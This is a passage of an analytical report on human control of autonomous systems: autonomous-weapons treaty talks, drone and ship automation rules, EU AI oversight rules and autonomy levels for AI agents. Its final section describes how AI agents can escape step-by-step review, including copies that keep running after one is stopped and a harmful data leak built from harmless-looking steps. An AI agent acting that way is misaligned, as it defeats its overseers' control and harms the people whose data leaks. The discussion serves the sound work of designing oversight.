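The usual proposal has two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. Few governments want to ban everything that meets the ICRC's definition, and the ICRC doesn't want that either.

The first tier of the December draft prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with the law of armed conflict for some other reason. It also prohibited using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second tier consisted mostly of the measures for human judgement and control.

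The prohibitions add little, because they cover weapons and attacks that are already illegal. An army that considers its drone lawful now will still consider it lawful under the treaty. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions so that the text would do more than restate existing law.

The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or that have a target profile representing people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

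The second addition would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning but may be full of schoolchildren again by the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military object. This rule would not affect missile defences, but it would prohibit an autonomous attack on a petrol station, like the one reported in Zaporizhzhia.

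The two rules would be much easier to check than whether human control is "meaningful", since inspectors could ask what a weapon's software is designed to recognise. They would still allow a munition that recognises army trucks to kill the 20 soldiers inside one, while banning a munition that recognises a single sniper. The ICRC's distinction is still sensible, because a person can surrender in a second and software may not detect it. Stop Killer Robots wants a similar ban on weapons that target people, and also on any that humans cannot meaningfully control.

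### Whether a person must decide each attack

Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the subject, places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These duties fall on people, as the December draft also stated, but no article requires a person to approve each target.

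When and how often someone has to weigh the danger to civilians depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander sends a drone with six missiles to search a valley for an hour, and it destroys four tanks at four separate times. If the whole search is one attack, the commander can weigh the danger once, before launch. If each missile fired is a separate attack, someone has to weigh it four times, and the commander cannot do so in advance without knowing where the tanks will be.

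Those who think existing law is enough can point to artillery, since nobody expects a new legal assessment for each of the 100 shells a battery may fire in a barrage. But a barrage is over in minutes, whereas the drone may find its fourth tank beside a clinic 50 minutes later. The law is probably better read as requiring a human assessment that still holds when the weapon strikes. Operators can meet that requirement by approving each target or by tightly limiting the area and duration of the attack. This reading doesn't resolve the ICRC's concern about surrendering soldiers or the problem in the bus example, because the facts in those cases can change too quickly for any assessment made before launch to remain valid.

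Hardly anyone disputes the December draft's principle on responsibility for errors, which is that states and individuals answer for the use of LAWS and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone meant harm. Convicting a person is harder because it requires proving intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz and other supporters of a treaty want to close that gap in accountability.

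Their opponents can correctly reply that such gaps are not new, since nobody has committed a war crime if a guided bomb's fin breaks and the bomb hits a house. But a flaw in recognition software may affect every copy, whereas a broken fin affects one bomb and investigators can find it. Without records, it may be impossible to tell whether the software, the operator or the commander's instructions caused a death. A duty to keep those records would help courts more than another statement that machines bear no responsibility.

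### The September text

By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70, including 66 members of the convention. The group needed everyone's agreement, and its mandate was about to expire.

In den Bosch circulated a shorter draft on 3 September. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the UN's transcript of that day's session, shows why In den Bosch deleted one paragraph in seeking consensus. The December version of that paragraph said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" would have weakened obligations that already exist.

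The next day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that, according to diplomats, the US and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The chair suggested stopping the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting officially finish on time. The adoption of the group's report is dated Friday 4 September, although AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the agreement on Saturday.

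The losses are clear from what delegations regretted the following week.

| Subject | In earlier drafts | In the adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibited | No such prohibition, according to Brazil |
| Reliability, predictability and traceability | Required | Removed, according to Brazil and Cuba |
| Weapons that change their own mission | Human intervention needed for significant changes | Limits missing, according to France |
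| Practical guidance on human control | Detailed measures | Important parts missing, according to Panama |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard required | Removed, according to Cuba |

States even disagree about whether the report keeps the two tiers. France said it confirmed them, while Cuba regretted that they were gone. Both were probably responding to the same prohibitions, which Brazil called diluted.

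The most serious reported loss is a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced it out. Panama's complaint about missing guidance fits this account. However, the December draft required a human assessment of legal obligations, in particular about the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, and did not plainly require anyone to review each target.

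How easily the deletion can be defended therefore depends on what the requirement covered. If a person had to review every target before the weapon fired, the rule would have put a human in the loop for target selection and banned Phalanx's automatic mode. Many governments that support a treaty would have objected to that too. If someone had to check only the target types or a list before launch, removing the rule is harder to defend, because such a check takes a few minutes and would not slow a missile defence.

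### The reasons of the opponents and supporters

American diplomats think existing law governs the conduct of war, and they prefer something like guidelines rather than a treaty. Le Poidevin reports that Russia, India and Turkey support this position, and that a senior diplomat thought the American stance had hardened over six months. At the preparatory meeting, though, the US delegate praised the new definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, and asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions, legal and technical subgroups, and exchanges about how each country applies the law.

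Detailed work of that kind could be useful, but it could also postpone a treaty indefinitely. The American case also has a weakness, because the same delegate said the group had run out of time to agree on how existing rules apply to these weapons. If the United States and its allies can't yet agree on what the law requires, it is hard to argue that the law is clear enough.

Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for imposing new restrictions in advance and claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. That could prove right for weapons that recognise military vehicles more accurately than tired soldiers do, but the delegate offered no evidence. India warned against stigmatising new technology and reminded the other delegations that countries face different threats.

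Supporters of a treaty want common rules because each government now interprets the law for itself. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" and saw no use in another round of discussions. Mexico and New Zealand agreed that the group had already identified the issues. Switzerland prefers a binding treaty but was willing to combine binding rules with political commitments, which may be the most realistic compromise.

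### The First Committee vote and the November mandate

Governments that lack consensus in Geneva can still pass resolutions by vote at the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved its first resolution on these weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russia and India voted against it, China abstained, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. The committee passed another resolution in October 2026, which the ICRC, in a statement carried by Anews, describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, so voting for one commits a government to much less than signing a treaty does.

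The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, and that the final session lasted until after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

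The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The expert group may recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding protocol was "still open", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

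Both descriptions are accurate. The members have committed for the first time to producing an instrument rather than just its possible elements, though the same diplomats will debate the same text whichever verb describes their work. But a country that opposes a treaty has conceded nothing, because it can still block a protocol in 2028. Even if a protocol passed, it would take effect only after 20 states had accepted it, and it would bind only the states that accepted it.

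The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Russia, India and South Africa oppose moving the subject out of the convention. South Africa wants negotiations to begin but fears that rival forums would deepen the divisions between states.

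## Safety rules for civil drones, ships and software agents

Civil regulators worry mainly about accidents, and doing nothing is often dangerous for a moving vehicle. Unlike a missile, which stays on its launcher until someone approves the launch, a delivery drone keeps flying towards a helicopter while it waits for approval to avoid it. If the two are 900 metres apart and closing at 60 metres a second, they meet in 15 seconds. Regulators therefore have to specify who or what performs each task, and what happens if that person or machine fails, rather than simply prefer a human in the loop.

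### The JARUS levels

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities, drafts common drone rules for its members to adopt. JARUS (2023) published a method with six levels for assessing the automation of each function in a planned operation. According to EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, the word "autonomy" had caused a lot of confusion.

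| Level | Name | The machine's duty | The person's duty | Nearest loop category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | None | Performs the function | In |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Supports the person, for example with warnings | Performs the function | In |
| 2 | Task reduction | Takes over part of the work | Does the rest | Usually in |
| 3 | Supervised automation | Performs the function | Watches and intervenes when necessary | On |
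| 4 | Manage by exception | Performs the function and reports problems | Responds to alerts but need not watch | Between on and out |
| 5 | Full automation | Performs the function alone | Cannot intervene in real time | Out |

A delivery drone can operate at several of these levels at once. It might be at level 5 for keeping itself upright, level 4 for avoiding other aircraft, level 3 for landing, and level 0 for deciding whether the weather is good enough to fly, which a person does.

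At level 4 the machine has to detect its own errors, unlike in ordinary management by exception. If a drone's altimeter reads 40 metres too high and no other sensor contradicts it, the drone will descend too far without alerting anyone. A pilot who missed the error at level 3 might share the blame for a crash, but it would be unfair to blame a level 4 pilot who received no alert. More of the responsibility at level 4 should therefore fall on the manufacturer and the company operating the drone.

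### One person with many drones

Under Part 107, the US rules for small drones, a pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one at a time. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists uses such as package delivery, farming and surveying, at heights up to 400 feet. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for the overall safety of its flights, according to the training company Pilot Institute. Flight coordinators would monitor the drones in real time and intervene when needed. According to AirData, which sells drone software, each coordinator could oversee several drones at once, which would make the coordinator a human on the loop.

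The proposal also caps a delivery company's fleet at 100 active drones if the company uses the simpler of two kinds of approval. The cap limits the size of the business, but two coordinators would supervise 100 drones very differently from how 20 coordinators would.

*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA had not issued the final rule by 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. A White House office had been reviewing the rule since July. Until it takes effect, companies need special permission to assign several drones to one pilot.

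The proposed Part 108 would also require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, except when using an airport, in the airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of an old two-seater would have to spot a drone perhaps two metres wide. The loop categories don't show this transfer of responsibility to other pilots, because they cover only the drone and its operators. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January, and Ryan notes that government auditors later found gaps in its planning for collision avoidance.

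The European rules set no general limit on how many drones one person may oversee at once. EASA offers ready-made risk assessments for common types of flight, and in its 2024 rulebook these typically allow a pilot only one drone at a time. A company that wants one pilot to oversee ten must submit its own risk assessment and get authorisation from a national authority. This is slower than applying a fixed ratio, but it can take account of where the drones fly, and ten over farmland may well be easier to supervise than two over a city.

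The number of drones one coordinator can suitably handle also depends on whether problems come one at a time. Suppose a coordinator has 30 drones, each of which needs two minutes of help once in ten hours. That makes three alerts and six minutes of work an hour, so there is about a 10 percent chance that the coordinator is busy when a new alert arrives. But if a thunderstorm makes all 30 drones ask for help at once, the last one waits 58 minutes. Each drone therefore needs a safe action to take when nobody answers, such as landing at a site its company has chosen in advance.

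### The four degrees of ship autonomy

From 2018 to 2021 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, reviewed its treaties to find rules that assume a crew on board. For this review it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy.

| Degree | Where the people are | Who controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On board | The crew, with some automated functions that may run unsupervised at times |
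| 2 | On board and at a remote location | Remote operators, while the crew can take over |
| 3 | At a remote location only | Remote operators |
| 4 | Not specified | The ship's operating system makes the decisions |

The first three degrees depend mostly on where people are, while the fourth depends on who decides. A degree 3 ship that someone steers by joystick from an office has a human in the loop for steering. A degree 1 ship may follow its course unsupervised for a while, with a crew on board ready to take control. The higher degree therefore doesn't mean the computer does more. IMO acknowledged that the degrees were not a ranking and that a ship could operate at more than one during a voyage.

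The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reported that people in the field did not consider the automation levels used for cars directly transferable to vessels, because the operating environment at sea is so different.

### How the new shipping code replaced them

IMO adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code covers cargo ships and is voluntary for now (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). It does not apply to warships.

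IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) uses "modes of operation" instead of the four degrees. IACS (2023), the association of societies that inspect and classify ships, reported that IMO's safety committee had agreed on the term in June 2023. A mode records whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are on board. The ship's owner must also describe which person or software performs each function, who supervises it and where they are. All of this can change between phases of a voyage.

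The code divides navigation into four functions, each of which can have a different mode. This is close to the table of functions by phase that critics of autonomy levels prefer. The loop categories in the last column are an interpretation.

| Function | What IMO expects of an autonomous system | Loop category |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage planning | The system uses or changes a plan only after the master approves it | In |
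| Situational awareness | The system monitors the surroundings continuously and makes its analysis available | On, if someone checks it |
| Avoiding collisions and grounding | The system acts in good time, and a person can override it | On, if someone is watching |
| Following the route | The system stays within set limits and alerts the master if it has to leave the plan | On, if someone is watching |

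Overriding a ship at sea is usually more realistic than vetoing a defensive gun. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close at 30 knots. If they detect each other at 6 nautical miles and must turn by 2, the operator has eight minutes to intervene. In a harbour, a ship moving at 3 metres a second towards a tug 300 metres ahead has only 100 seconds, and a heavy ship needs much of that time to stop or turn.

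The IMO wants operators to have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control, and a simple override independent of the system it interrupts. A ship that can no longer stay within its design limits must enter a fallback state, which its designers must define and test in advance. The ship might stop in open water or continue slowly to an anchorage. One fallback may not be enough, since stopping is dangerous in a narrow channel.

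### The master ashore

Every ship under the code has a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene, whatever the mode of operation. The master must be on board if anyone else is, but may otherwise work from a remote operations centre. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at a time.

The IMO handles the supervision of several ships through approvals. If a centre is approved to control one ship and its owner adds a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. Each ship keeps its own document on minimum staffing, and a master plan for the centre coordinates the watches. Screens that show alerts from several ships must sort the alerts by ship and let an operator pass some ships to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm, which is sensible because a failed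 satellite link could leave every ship needing attention at once.

Under the international safety code for autonomous ships, an autonomous system determines its actions "without human intervention". This describes how the system normally works and doesn't mean that nobody can intervene, so a human can be on the loop. The definition therefore conflicts with the demand for human oversight less than it may appear. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the legal scholar Friedman (2026) thinks the two seem to contradict each other, and doubts whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice.

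Her doubts are more convincing about the rule that operators must always be able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". Experiments on automation suggest that people who have only been watching often take over badly. The IMO does call for watch duties that keep people attentive, but this is hard to achieve after several quiet nights at sea.

Friedman, who worked from a late draft, also argues that the rules on minimum staffing count against real autonomy. This objection is weak against the adopted text, which lets remote operators fill some or all of the required positions. The text does leave open her question of whether software that steers a ship from a computer ashore is remote, autonomous or both, because it defines remote operation only as operation from outside the ship.

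The timetable has slipped. In 2023 IACS expected the voluntary code in late 2024 and a mandatory one in the first half of 2026. IMO now aims to adopt the mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations found the new timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. Governments are supposed to collect experience with the voluntary code first, but the committee ran out of time to plan how they would do this and postponed the planning to its December meeting.

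### The loop terms in European AI policy

Software that controls no vehicle can also act with or without approval. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted two of the loop terms in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and added a third category:

- Human in the loop: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought often neither possible nor desirable.
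- Human on the loop: people can intervene while designing the system, and monitor its operation.
- Human in command: people oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, if at all.

The second definition is much looser than the one for vehicles. A bank that adjusts its loan software every quarter and reads a monthly report on the results could claim to have a human on the loop, even though nobody could stop a wrong refusal before it reached the customer.

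"Human in command" covers the decision whether to use the machine at all, which the other terms leave out. It is compatible with all three vehicle categories, so it is not a further step on the same scale.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) covers human oversight but does not use the loop terms. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

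Such a list is more useful than a loop category, but it sets no minimum time for a review, and the word "proportionate" leaves much to the provider's judgment. Lawmakers also exempted military systems and left most civil drones and ships to separate safety rules, which are supposed to take these requirements into account later.

### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps such as searching files, writing code and sending messages. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer can only watch and use an emergency stop. The researchers treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent can still have a low level of autonomy.

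The approver level puts a human in the loop for only some of the agent's actions. The agent asks for approval when it is stuck or reaches a type of action that needs consent, such as a payment, and the human is at most on the loop for everything else. The level also depends on the agent recognising which of its actions are risky.

In September 2026 Anthropic used a scale to rate how far its model Claude leads the company's own AI research. According to its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The scale calls this level AL4, and humans still supervise the work. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

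That is an important weakness. If Claude led 18 percent of the work and the raters wrongly counted a tenth of the rest, the result would also be about 26 percent. But the same error rate would have produced a figure of at least 10 percent in February, so a constant bias can't explain the increase. The bias could have grown if the rating models changed or the newer work was harder to judge. People outside the company would need to rate a sample to find out.

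The rating also doesn't determine the loop category. A researcher supervising work that Claude leads may approve each experiment before it starts, monitor it and stop it if necessary, or read the results a day later.

### Steps, copies and the moment of release

The silence test, which asks what happens if the human does nothing, also works for software agents. If an agent prepares an email and the user doesn't respond, the agent may send it or wait for approval. Each function can again be graded separately, since the same agent might read files freely but need approval to delete them.

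A software agent can take too many steps for a person to approve each one. At ten seconds per approval, a task with 2,000 steps would need more than five and a half hours of approvals, which defeats the purpose of using the agent. If only 20 steps need approval, a user can spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour. But someone has to decide in advance which 20 steps need approval, and nobody reviews a harmful step outside that list.

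A company can start 50 copies of a software agent in moments, whereas it would have to buy 50 drones. If each copy needs 20 approvals and each approval takes three minutes, reviewing them all would take 50 hours. The copies also probably share the same flaws, as identical weapons do, and stopping one copy doesn't stop the others or any programs the copies have already started.

With an armed drone, the last chance to refuse usually comes just before weapon release. Some software actions, such as sending a payment or publishing a document, have a similar moment, but harm can also build up through steps that look innocent. An agent might copy a customer list into a project folder in step 300 and make the folder public in step 1,400 because a colleague needs a different file in it. A reviewer who sees only step 1,400 would have no reason to object.

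People can often undo what a software agent did, unlike the damage from a bomb. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup or test an agent's changes on a copy of its database. It can therefore reasonably let the agent work unsupervised on the copy and require approval before the changes reach the real system. Backups don't help once private data has left the company, so it is better to require approval just before such data is sent out than at most earlier steps.
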